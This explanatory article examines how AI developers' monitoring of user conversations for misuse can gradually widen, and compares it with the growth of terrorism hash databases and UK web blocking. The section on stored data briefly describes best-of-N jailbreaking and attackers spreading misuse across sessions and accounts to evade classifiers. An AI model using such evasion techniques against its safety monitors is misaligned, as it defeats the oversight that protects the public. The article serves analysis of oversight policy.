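# Scope creep in AI developers' monitoring of user conversations for misuse

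## What is scope creep in the monitoring of AI conversations?

Companies that run AI chatbots check users' conversations for signs of misuse. Automated systems scan the conversations, staff read some of those flagged, and the company may then close the account or contact the police. Scope creep is the gradual expansion of this monitoring beyond its original stated purpose. Scholars of surveillance and technology law usually call this function creep, and apply the term to systems as different as DNA databases and face recognition.

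### Why developers monitor

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal deals with one message at a time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the main reason for looking further in its public notice *Our commitment to community safety* (2026): a message that seems harmless alone can belong to a worrying pattern, within a long conversation or across several. Refusals also fail, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows long. A refusal also leaves the person free to try again, with different wording or from a new account. When OpenAI finds an offence serious enough for a ban, it aims to disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and detect attempts to open new ones, all of which requires some record of who did what.

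Another reason is legal. In the United States, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that this duty applies whether or not any danger is imminent. In an emergency, US law also permits a provider to report planned violence, but does not require it to.

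What counts as misuse depends on the developer's usage policy, a published list of forbidden uses. OpenAI's list includes threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development, illicit activity, the destruction of property and attempts to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits anything to the company's model, Claude: people using the app, businesses that build on the model, customers who reach it through a cloud provider, and the end users of other companies' products that include Claude. The policy can therefore apply to someone who has never opened an account with Anthropic.

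Much of the enforcement relies on classifiers, which are models that score a message or conversation for a kind of forbidden content. Hash matching detects known illegal files by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints. Either can produce a flag, an automated mark that a conversation or account may break the policy. In human review, staff or contractors read the flagged conversations. If they see a danger to other people, the company may make a referral, which is a report to the police on its own initiative. In a government request, an authority asks for a user's data, usually because it already suspects someone. Cheon and colleagues stress that with a referral, the company finds the suspicious conversation itself, by its own criteria.

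### The five parts of scope

Scope here means five things: the content the developer looks for, the users and products covered, what data the developer keeps and for how long, who receives that data, and the threshold for acting. A developer can change each one separately, so anyone who compares only the lists of forbidden topics will miss changes to the other four.

Changes in the content sought are the easiest to see, because usage policies are public. On 15 August 2025 Anthropic announced a revision to its policy, effective a month later. Under the heading of cybersecurity and agentic use (the use of models that carry out tasks on a computer rather than just answer questions), Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cited rapid advances in the preceding year. According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, the new section forbade, among other things, the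 malicious compromise of computers, networks and infrastructure. Anthropic said its goal was clarity and detail. A new section may therefore spell out an old prohibition or add a new one, so a longer policy is only weak evidence of wider monitoring.

The clearest example of monitoring expanding to more users and products concerns business customers with zero data retention, a contract setting under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after the reply. In 2026 Anthropic made such storage a condition of using its most capable models, which it calls covered models. The change affected only organisations that had zero data retention, whether they used Claude directly or through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and other customers had nothing to configure.

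The same decision changed what Anthropic keeps. Under zero data retention, Anthropic still keeps customers' classifier results to enforce its usage policy, and it may store their text to comply with the law or combat misuse. For covered models, it keeps every prompt and reply for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping them longer. When a customer moved to one of these models, Anthropic went from keeping mostly classifier results to keeping the full text.

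A company can start sharing what its monitoring finds with more people without changing what the classifiers look for. In August 2025 OpenAI described referring threats against others to the police and said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. That autumn it added parental controls. If the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent but does not share the conversation. By April 2026 it was preparing a similar feature for adults, who would name a trusted contact to be told when they may need support. Because the adult chooses the contact, this expansion differs from one that the company imposes.

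Changes in the threshold are the hardest to see from outside because changing a few words can be enough. OpenAI's August 2025 notice allowed referral in cases of "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI had suspended the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. After the shooting, the company told the Canadian government that it had already made its criteria more flexible. Its April 2026 notice kept the word "imminent" but made allowance for users who do not explicitly discuss the target, means or timing of an attack. The main standard is worded almost as before, but it can now cover conversations that a strict reading of the older text would have excluded.

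### Koops's definition

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops gave the standard account of the general phenomenon in *The concept of function creep* (2021). He observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep", but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

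Each part of that definition excludes something. "Proper activity" means what a system is supposed to do, so an employee who reads a neighbour's chats out of curiosity commits an abuse but does not cause creep. "Transformative" means that the change must be one of kind, so it is growth rather than creep when a developer's user base doubles and it scans twice as many conversations for the same things. "Imperceptibly" means that the change happens in steps too small for people to notice that the system has become a different one. "Therewith" ties the last element to the others, so people have grounds to contest the change because it altered what the system is for and they had no occasion to object while it was happening.

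Koops lists slowness, invisibility and stealth among the connotations of "creep", and slowness is harmful in itself. Readers who compare each version of a policy with the one before find a minor edit every time, though the latest version may describe a different system from the first. Koops describes this as non-linear change that looks linear, and says that calling it function creep makes the change visible and demands a debate about it. A course summary on digital ethics, *function creep*, adds that people may grow used to changes they would have rejected at the start.

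Cheon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a single conversation. They follow it through five stages: the user writes to the model, a system scans the text, a person reads it, the company sends it to the police, and prosecutors or courts use it. The purpose shifts from producing a reply to punishment, though each handover changes it only a little. They therefore compare every stage with the original conversation rather than with the previous stage. Successive versions of a monitoring policy should likewise be compared with the original version.

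A common definition of *function creep* fits AI monitoring badly. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes it as gradual expansion without an explicit decision, which makes the process hard to detect or control. Taken literally, that would exclude almost everything AI developers do, because somebody at the company does decide to rewrite a policy and usually dates the change. But the expansion as a whole may still lack a decision. A company can approve a new forbidden use, a longer storage period and a looser referral standard, each on its merits, without anyone having considered their combined effect.

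### When widening is justified

Monitoring sometimes expands in response to a real harm. A developer that wrote its rules for a chatbot and then released a tool that operates computers would be careless not to update them. OpenAI says openly that it adjusts its detection methods and escalation criteria in response to observed usage and emerging risks, which seems necessary when the people it is trying to catch also adapt.

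Cheon and colleagues would generally limit referrals to the police to cases of imminent danger to an identifiable person, place or group. They would allow an exception, because a strict rule would miss a user who writes about having bought a gun for an attack but has not set a date or place. In such a case, the company could refer the user if a human reviewer confirms both the intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out, and if the company has published the exception in advance. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that looser criteria may lead companies to report people based on predictions of what they might do rather than plans revealed in their conversations.

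So an extension and a case of creep can have the same content and differ only in how the change came about. Koops, as reported in Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, advises those who run a system to assess regularly how it functions and to discuss the effects of possible creep. If creep has occurred, they should argue why the change fits the system's purpose and, where necessary, take measures to make it more acceptable. When a developer argues for an extension in the open, users and critics can respond to its reasons. The extension may still be a bad idea, and a change made quietly may turn out to be harmless.

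Kornweitz doubts that creep is a deviation, arguing that algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed. Employers who install a system to control access to company grounds can also use it to track attendance or check whether workers wear face masks. In his view, treating each new use as an anomaly implies a control over the technology that nobody has, and accepts the owners' stated purpose without question. He also points out that the prospect of a new use can cause harm before anyone puts it into practice. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would retaliate against them as suspected suppliers of data to American agencies, although Palantir had no access to personal data.

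His objection is strongest where the stated purpose is broad. Anthropic says that its usage policy is intended to keep its products from being used to create or contribute to real-world harm. Almost any expansion of monitoring fits that purpose. If that purpose is the standard, scope creep becomes impossible by definition, so the standard has to be the most specific promise that the developer made about a given part of the scope. That promise can be hard to identify. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that none of the companies stated which of its documents defines the scope of referral. OpenAI's safety notice limits referral to risks of harm to others, while its privacy policy keeps a general right to share data with governments to protect rights and property.

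### A test for each change

Five questions follow from this, and they can be put to any change in monitoring.

1. What purpose did the developer state first? The most specific statement counts, and where documents conflict the conflict is part of the answer.
2. What changed? The answer should name the part of the scope that moved and measure the distance from the first version, not only from the last.
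3. Who decided? A company acting alone, a legislature and a customer who ticks a box stand in different positions, and people who object must know whom to address.
4. Did the developer announce it, when, and where? Cheon and colleagues found that OpenAI's looser referral criteria surfaced first outside its policy documents, in a letter to the Canadian government. A public notice followed two months later, but the privacy policy that OpenAI updated in September 2026 did not take up the new criterion.
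5. Can the change be reversed? An expiry date or a scheduled review gives opponents an occasion to end it. Without one, they have to create the occasion themselves.

The fifth question draws partly on work about a different system. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national scheme, which several of them helped build, for tracing AI agents to the people behind them. They warn that an authority allowed to trace agents for serious crime may extend tracing to administrative infractions, civil disputes and routine surveillance, and that no technical design can rule this out. To make such creep detectable and reversible, they propose an independent oversight body with real enforcement power, periodic review with sunset provisions (under which rules lapse unless renewed), and published statistics on how often the authority uses its power.

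The storage rule for covered models shows that these questions can lead to different conclusions. Anthropic decided on the change and published it, with instructions for the customers affected. It has also offered to reverse the change in part, saying that from autumn 2026 it would phase in an arrangement under which organisations can keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. The first question is harder to answer. Anthropic had told customers with zero data retention that it would not store their text except where the law or the fight against misuse required it. One can read the 30-day rule as applying that exception to more powerful models, or as making storage the norm for them. The change is contestable in Koops's sense, though hardly imperceptible.

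## How is a conversation flagged and read?

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT when a certain office building is busiest, and a week earlier, in another conversation, he wrote angrily about losing his job there. A courier might ask the same question. Whether anyone at OpenAI reads it depends on a series of steps that the large developers run in roughly the same order. If a conversation is flagged, staff may read it, and the company then dismisses the matter, warns the user, bans the account or investigates further. A banned user can appeal.

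### Automated detection

OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). OpenAI also uses reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), hash matching, and blocklists of items already known to be forbidden, such as web addresses. Anthropic and its outside search provider likewise block addresses that carry CSAM or break Anthropic's policy, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

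OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-step check for biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier first picks out content on the subject, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then reviews the selection. The classifier is tuned to miss as little as possible, so it will probably catch a student's biology homework along with a request for help with a pathogen, and Safety Reasoner then has to distinguish between them.

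Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude and can run several at once, each looking for one kind of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can automatically add instructions to the background text that guides Claude's answers, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may also make its detection temporarily more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules, so the same words could be flagged for one user and not for another. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that its filters sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content.

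Google's procedure depends on the product. For developers who build on its Gemini models, automated systems scan the traffic, and staff may manually review a project that consistently looks suspicious, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* covers businesses that use Google's ordinary models through its cloud service. Classifiers run first, and Google may log a customer's prompts only if the classifiers detect something that needs investigation. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. For models that Google designates "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google first logs every prompt and response, then analyses the logs.

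### Human review

OpenAI's reviewers consider the flagged message along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the person meant. If a classifier flagged the question about the office building, a reviewer might therefore also see the complaint from the week before. A stranger would then have read that complaint, whether it incriminated the man or cleared him.

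The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a violation, or pass the case on for closer review. Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, rating the risk by structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Any referral to the police comes from this last stage.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the OpenAI staff who carry out this procedure as a tiny group that has to trawl through millions of messages and cannot keep up. Careful reading in context takes time, and the longer the queue, the longer it takes to reach a real threat among the false ones.

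Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older account, describes a system in which rules and thresholds trigger automated actions, while people audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. For Anthropic's covered models, no employee can read a stored conversation by default. According to the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a flag is one of several possible reasons a small set of approved reviewers can be given access, and each access is logged.

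At Google, human reviewers can read a chat that was never flagged. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that reviewers read a subset of conversations to judge the quality of the answers and suggest better ones. They also read chats for safety and to deal with violations of Google's terms. Users can turn off the Keep Activity setting to stop future reading for quality, but not for safety. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. This protects the user's identity but should make it harder for a contractor to check a suspicious message against what the same person wrote earlier.

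### Warnings, bans and appeals

Once a reviewer or an automated rule finds a violation, the companies differ in how quickly they punish it. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately for any offence it considers bannable. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), it bans and reports users who upload child abuse material or ask for it. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI notifies that company and gives it a chance to ban the user. If the problem persists, OpenAI bans the company.

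Anthropic also issues warnings. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to businesses that connect their own software to Claude depend on the amount of forbidden activity across the whole account, so a business may get a warning because of what its customers typed.

Google's sanctions for developers who use Gemini are more gradual. Google may first email the developer to ask about the use, then limit access, suspend it or, as a last resort, close the account, which also ends access to other Google services. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, ordinary users who repeatedly violate the rules can also face restrictions on their whole Google account, which for many people holds their email and photographs.

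All three companies accept appeals. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) gives a target of ten business days for finishing reviews, though complex cases may take longer. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026, a little over one for every ten appeals. This ratio is a poor measure of how often the monitoring makes mistakes, because some people who were wrongly banned never appeal, and Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to conversations, such as being opened from an unsupported country.

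Users can appeal only after a sanction, so if a reviewer reads a conversation and dismisses the flag, the user has nothing to appeal. None of the three companies says it tells these users that someone read their conversation. They have the best reason to object to wider monitoring, but they are unlikely to know that it has affected them.

### Three methods of detection

How easily a developer can widen the search depends on the method. Hash matching is the narrowest, since it finds only files whose digital fingerprints are already on a list. OpenAI uses fingerprints of files flagged by its own child safety team and a library vetted by Thorn, which builds child-protection software. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's advice to other developers, also recommends lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. To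 add a new category, somebody has to find the files, confirm what they show and compute their fingerprints. The software works the same way whatever the files depict, but it cannot recognise a newly made image or a typed request.

A trained classifier can flag material that isn't on a list of known files. People collect thousands of examples and label each as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier isn't given the policy, but learns what the unsafe examples have in common. Of the 15,079 child safety reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, hash matching, which checks files against such lists, produced 12,614. A classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018 that the lists alone would have missed.

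Trained classifiers run quickly and take little compute, but each new category needs its own labelled examples, and changing a definition means retraining the classifier. Examples for some categories are hard to obtain lawfully. OpenAI points out that American law forbids developers from testing their models with real or simulated CSAM.

In the third method, a language model reads the policy. In October 2025 OpenAI published a working example, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes that anyone may download, modify and use. The model takes a written policy and the content to check, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. To look for something else, the operator supplies a different policy. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find reviews that look fake. Neither use has much to do with safety, and OpenAI presents this flexibility as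 an advantage.

The released models are a public version of Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments of how a policy applied to a given text. The model therefore learned to apply written rules in general, including rules it was not trained on. Anthropic has specially trained some of its classifiers and only "prompted" others, meaning that it gives an ordinary Claude model written instructions.

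### Why a new category is now cheap

Developers can add a new category to some monitoring models just by pasting in a written policy. In March 2026 OpenAI released policies for gpt-oss-safeguard and similar models to help other developers protect teenagers. They covered six subjects, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals, and romantic or violent roleplay. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) encouraged developers to adapt and extend them. Writing the policies well took outside experts and a review of research, since a vague definition produces inconsistent enforcement. But the model will still return verdicts if a developer skips that work.

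The older methods slowed such decisions down, which was an unintended safeguard. A company that had to collect and label thousands of examples needed a budget, several weeks and the agreement of several people, any of whom might ask whether the new category belonged in the system. With a written policy, one employee can draft a paragraph and have it running the same day. OpenAI says Safety Reasoner lets it update policies in live products faster than it could retrain a classifier. Removing the delay makes it easier to take the small, separate steps in Koops's account of function creep.

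Developers can now narrow a policy as easily as they can widen it. OpenAI often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A written policy is also easier to inspect than a trained classifier, whose boundary nobody can read. If a developer published the policies it uses, outsiders could compare versions line by line. OpenAI has not gone that far, and it notes that the teen policies do not reflect the full extent of its internal ones. The model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide, because it can contain invented content that does not match the policy, as OpenAI warned in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

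Running a reasoning model on every message is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total computing. This is one reason OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks.

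Accuracy also suffers as categories multiply. OpenAI tested its models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3 percent of the texts, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2 percent. The test is harsh, since a model that was right 93 percent of the time on each of ten policies would score only 48 percent if its errors were unrelated. But errors add up for users in the same way, because each policy the system checks their messages against is another chance of a mistaken flag.

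### Why detecting patterns requires stored data

The question about the office building looks suspicious only when read alongside what the man wrote a week earlier. A system that scores each message and then discards it cannot connect the two messages, however good its classifiers are.

Developers make the same argument about organised misuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. Anthropic says that some of these attacks become visible only across many requests, as do espionage and extortion campaigns. Attackers can also spread a job over several sessions and accounts, or work through a business customer's stolen login.

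Anthropic looks for such patterns using a method called hierarchical summarisation. A model briefly summarises each interaction, and the summaries are then analysed together for account-level problems. An operation that runs hundreds of fake social media profiles may make only harmless-looking requests for short posts, so it can be detected only from the combined summaries. Investigators also compare an account's activity with typical use and check it against outside sources such as industry reports and hacker forums.

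The argument establishes that someone has to keep the data for a while, but not that the developer must hold it or that the developer's staff must be able to read it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced designs that separate these things. Anthropic's design uses the customer-controlled storage it offered for covered models. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how Anthropic's automated systems analyse the records there and send flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI can still use that signal to decide on enforcement, and a customer can choose to share the conversation to contest the decision. The exception is images flagged as possible CSAM, which OpenAI keeps for manual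 review.

Google uses a variant of this process for a restricted version of Gemini 4 Argon that has looser cybersecurity limits. The logs stay inside the customer's environment, and Google Cloud turns them into anonymised "shingles", which are short overlapping fragments of text. Computers can compare these fragments to find near-copies, which should help detect an attack made of hundreds of similar prompts.

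All of these arrangements are for business customers. Those that let the customer review its own flags have a weakness, because a firm that is itself misusing the model has no reason to act on them, whereas a bank has good reason to act on a stolen login. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI learns that something is wrong even if it cannot read the conversation.

OpenAI notes that its teen policies can be used for offline analysis as well as real-time filtering. Anyone can write such a policy in an afternoon, and a developer that stores conversations could then run it over messages people wrote before the policy existed. How far back the developer could search depends on how long it keeps conversations.

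### How many innocent users a flag catches

Even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and that one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. The monitoring catches 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. After the monitoring misses an attack, the company loosens the threshold, and the system now catches 95 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent.

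| Each week | Original threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People planning violence whom the system flags | 1,080 | 1,140 |
| Innocent people whom it flags | about 1.2 million | about 6 million |
| Share of flags that are real | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 5,300 |
| Full-time reviewers needed, at two minutes per flag | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |

The change raises the detection rate from 90 to 95 percent. It finds 60 more dangerous people but also flags about 4.8 million more innocent ones, or 80,000 for each additional case, which the detection rate alone doesn't show. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens to those 4.8 million people. If a second program clears them within seconds, they lose little. If employees read their conversations, strangers will see many people's fiction, jokes or worst moods.

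A second automated check greatly reduces the reading. If it passed on 90 percent of the real cases flagged at the original threshold and 1 percent of the false ones, reviewers would receive 972 real cases and about 12,000 false ones, or roughly one real case in every 13. About a dozen people could read them all. However, the second check would dismiss 108 dangerous people whom the first had found. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because if one model wrongly flags a thriller writer's draft, the next may well do the same.

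Adding categories of misuse increases the number of users flagged, even if no threshold changes. If the company ran ten such detectors, each for a different kind of misuse, with the original 0.1 percent false alarm rate and no overlap in the people wrongly flagged, they would flag about 12 million innocent users a week.

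## How did scanning for child abuse images spread to other material?

Companies first used hash matching and web blocking against child sexual abuse material. Hash matching later spread to terrorist propaganda, and British courts extended web blocking to pirated films and then to shops selling fake luxury watches. Most of the reasons that companies, campaigners and judges gave for each extension are on record.

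### From abuse images to terrorist propaganda

On 15 December 2009 Microsoft donated a program called PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) (Microsoft, 2009). It converts a picture to greyscale, lays a grid over it and gives each square a number. Together the numbers form a hash that can match copies of the picture, even altered ones. The first target was narrow. When Facebook became the first outside service to adopt the program, Microsoft said it had worked with NCMEC to find "the worst of the worst images of pre-pubescent sexual abuse". Microsoft (2015) later described the target as known illegal images of child sexual abuse, which is broader but still tied to criminal law.

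Scanning next spread to terrorist content. On 5 December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that governments in America and Europe had pressed the industry to act after attacks in Paris and Brussels. In their joint statement, Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, the companies promised to share hashes of only the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos they had removed, those most likely to break all four companies' rules. A match would not lead to automatic removal, because each company would review the content under its own policy.

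The companies still needed a rule for what counted as terrorist, and no agreed international definition existed. In 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which became independent in 2020 and runs the database. In *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy*, GIFCT (2021) explained that the founders had agreed to accept only images and videos from entities on the UN Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List. In practice, nearly all of the content related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and other UN-designated groups.

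On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live. He was a far-right extremist, and the UN list did not cover his video. GIFCT created a separate "crisis bank" in the database for the video because it was spreading quickly across platforms and New Zealand had declared it illegal. In April GIFCT made this exception a standing procedure. If an attacker's footage shows murder or attempted murder and is spreading online, GIFCT can declare an incident, which allows members to share hashes of it. The procedure covers mass violence as well as terrorism. GIFCT used it that October for an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and in 2020 for a shooting in Glendale, Arizona.

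GIFCT next extended its database in response to a human rights assessment it had commissioned, which found a widespread view among the people consulted that the database focused too heavily on Islamist content and neglected white supremacists. In July 2021 GIFCT announced that it would add attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications, and web links flagged by Tech Against Terrorism. The new material would come from more groups, including the Proud Boys, and GIFCT would draw on lists from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to BusinessLive's *Antiterror body now targets much more white supremacist online content* (2021).

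In a 2021 report, GIFCT warned of "scope creep" if it selected content for its database by what the content depicts or teaches rather than by who made it. It noted that bomb-making instructions, for example, are legal and ordinary in many forums about hunting, military training or fireworks. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, told Reuters that the expansion made it more urgent for GIFCT to improve its transparency and accountability.

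### How far the terrorism database has grown

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes a move from "a narrow list-based focus to a more flexible, behavior-based framework". At the end of 2025, GIFCT's database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. About 92 percent of the hashes were labelled by type of behaviour. Of these labels, 76 percent were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16 percent for graphic violence, 6 percent for recruitment and instruction, and 2 percent for imminent threats.

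The 2021 rules used the same four types to describe material from groups on the UN list. GIFCT now presents behavioural labels as separate grounds for adding material to the database, alongside the UN list and declared incidents. Its figures do not distinguish hashes added on these grounds from those linked to a listed group, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the change has made.

Incidents account for about 13 percent of all hashes, up from about 7 percent in 2021. The largest group, nearly 120,000 hashes, relates to a single 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers showed in a video.

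The number of distinct items in the database has so far grown more slowly than the list of categories. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2023* reports 320,000 items in July 2021 and about 390,000 in 2023. GIFCT (2025) put the total at 408,000 in 2024, and it was the same a year later. Two of the three categories added in 2021 were manifestos and publications, yet the database contains only about 200 texts, although GIFCT also planned to hash pictures from such documents.

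The widening was also visible, whereas Koops's definition of function creep requires it to be imperceptible. GIFCT published its reasons, named the new categories and invited criticism. But the database now differs greatly from what the four companies promised in 2016, and every change to its categories that GIFCT describes is an expansion.

### From abuse sites to pirated films

BT, a British internet provider, launched its blocking system Cleanfeed in 2004. Cleanfeed uses an encrypted list of web addresses that contain child abuse images, which the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) supplies to providers and updates twice a day. *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (Arnold, 2014), a High Court judgment, describes how the system first checks whether a customer's request is going to a server that hosts anything on the list. If so, it checks the exact page, so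 it can block one website without blocking others on the same server.

BT knew that others might want to use Cleanfeed. In a 2004 briefing quoted by the Irish legal scholar McIntyre in *Newzbin2* (2011), BT's director of internet services said the company "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend it became too great. The director also thought copyright holders were unlikely to sue BT.

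In 2011 six film companies wanted BT to use Cleanfeed to block Newzbin2, a website that infringed their copyright (Horten, 2011, *20th Century Fox v BT*). A film industry representative explained that they chose BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology.

Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios on 28 July 2011. Section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act gave him the power to order the block whether or not Cleanfeed existed, but Cleanfeed helped him answer practical objections. He wrote that the order merely required BT to use "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that this was feasible and did not suggest that the cost was excessive. McIntyre argued that because BT already ran Cleanfeed, it could not defend itself by saying that blocking had no clear legal basis or that its obligations would be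 unclear.

The final order, dated 26 October 2011, applied to BT customers whose internet service included Cleanfeed, and using that system was enough for BT to comply, according to SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), a report by a British technology law society. The studios could send BT further addresses to block if the sole or main purpose of those addresses was to give access to Newzbin2. In 2004 BT had regarded switching Cleanfeed off as its own decision and its protection against scope creep. The order allowed BT to suspend the system temporarily if the studios agreed in writing, so BT now needed their consent to be sure that even a pause was lawful.

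### From pirated films to counterfeit watches

After Newzbin2, the providers stopped opposing copyright orders, and the court granted most of them without a hearing. By October 2014, film studios, record companies and the Premier League had obtained orders against about 40 websites. Richemont, the luxury group that owns Cartier and Montblanc, then asked the court to order Britain's five largest providers to block six websites selling counterfeits. Trade mark law had no equivalent of section 97A, so Richemont had to rely on the court's general power to grant injunctions.

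Arnold granted the orders on 17 October 2014. He again relied on the systems already in place, this time to find that one more order would cost the providers relatively little. They already had the necessary technology and had made much of the investment for other reasons, particularly to block the IWF's list and to offer parental controls.

The earlier orders also gave Richemont evidence that blocking worked. Among the top 100 sites linking to streamed video, British traffic to those blocked fell by 71 percent between January 2013 and May 2014, while traffic from the rest of the world rose by 28 percent. Arnold expected blocks on the counterfeit shops to be at least as effective, because their customers had little loyalty to a particular site.

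Arnold also considered how the orders might accumulate. Richemont argued that he should judge its application on its own merits, but he refused because the burden of one order depends on the others that courts have made or are likely to make. Richemont alone had confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites. Its application did not clearly explain why it chose these six, none of which seemed very popular, and Arnold wrote that this caused him "considerable concern". Even after considering the orders' combined effect, he concluded that the cost was not enough reason to refuse this one, and he allowed it.

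### How much the existing system mattered

McIntyre thought function creep was inevitable once Cleanfeed proved blocking worked. The providers' evidence in the Cartier case is more mixed, because several did not extend their original systems.

| Provider | Child abuse images | Copyright orders | Parental controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | Cleanfeed | Cleanfeed, later also a second system | The second system |
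| Sky | Mohawk | Hawkeye, developed for this purpose | A third system |
| TalkTalk | Detica | A system bought for parental controls | The same system |
| Virgin | Web Blocker 2 | Web Blocker 2, after changes | Apparently a separate system |
| EE | A separate system | A system supplied by BT | Optional software on the customer's computer |

Only BT and Virgin used the same system for abuse images and copyright. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a new one. TalkTalk used its abuse-image system only for abuse images and blocked the pirate sites with other equipment. Limiting a tool to its original purpose therefore did not stop blocking from spreading to other material.

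Cleanfeed probably made the first copyright blocking order easier to obtain in 2011, because BT would have had stronger objections without it. That order made the ones that followed almost routine. But providers later paid for new systems, which suggests that the courts could eventually have ordered copyright blocking without Cleanfeed.

The other extension was parental controls, which covered lawful material such as pornography, gambling and social networking. The government pressed providers to offer these filters, but customers could choose whether to use them. Among new customers, take-up ranged from 4.3 percent at Virgin to 36 percent at TalkTalk.

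### Why some scanning stayed with abuse images

Some uses of hash matching have not widened in this way. Microsoft said in *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013) that it used PhotoDNA on its search engine, email and file storage services to stop people from redistributing abuse images. The hash lists that NCMEC and the IWF supply are still lists of CSAM, and AI developers now use them for the same purpose. The terms on which Microsoft shared PhotoDNA, control of the lists, and the legal definition of CSAM may have helped keep these uses from widening.

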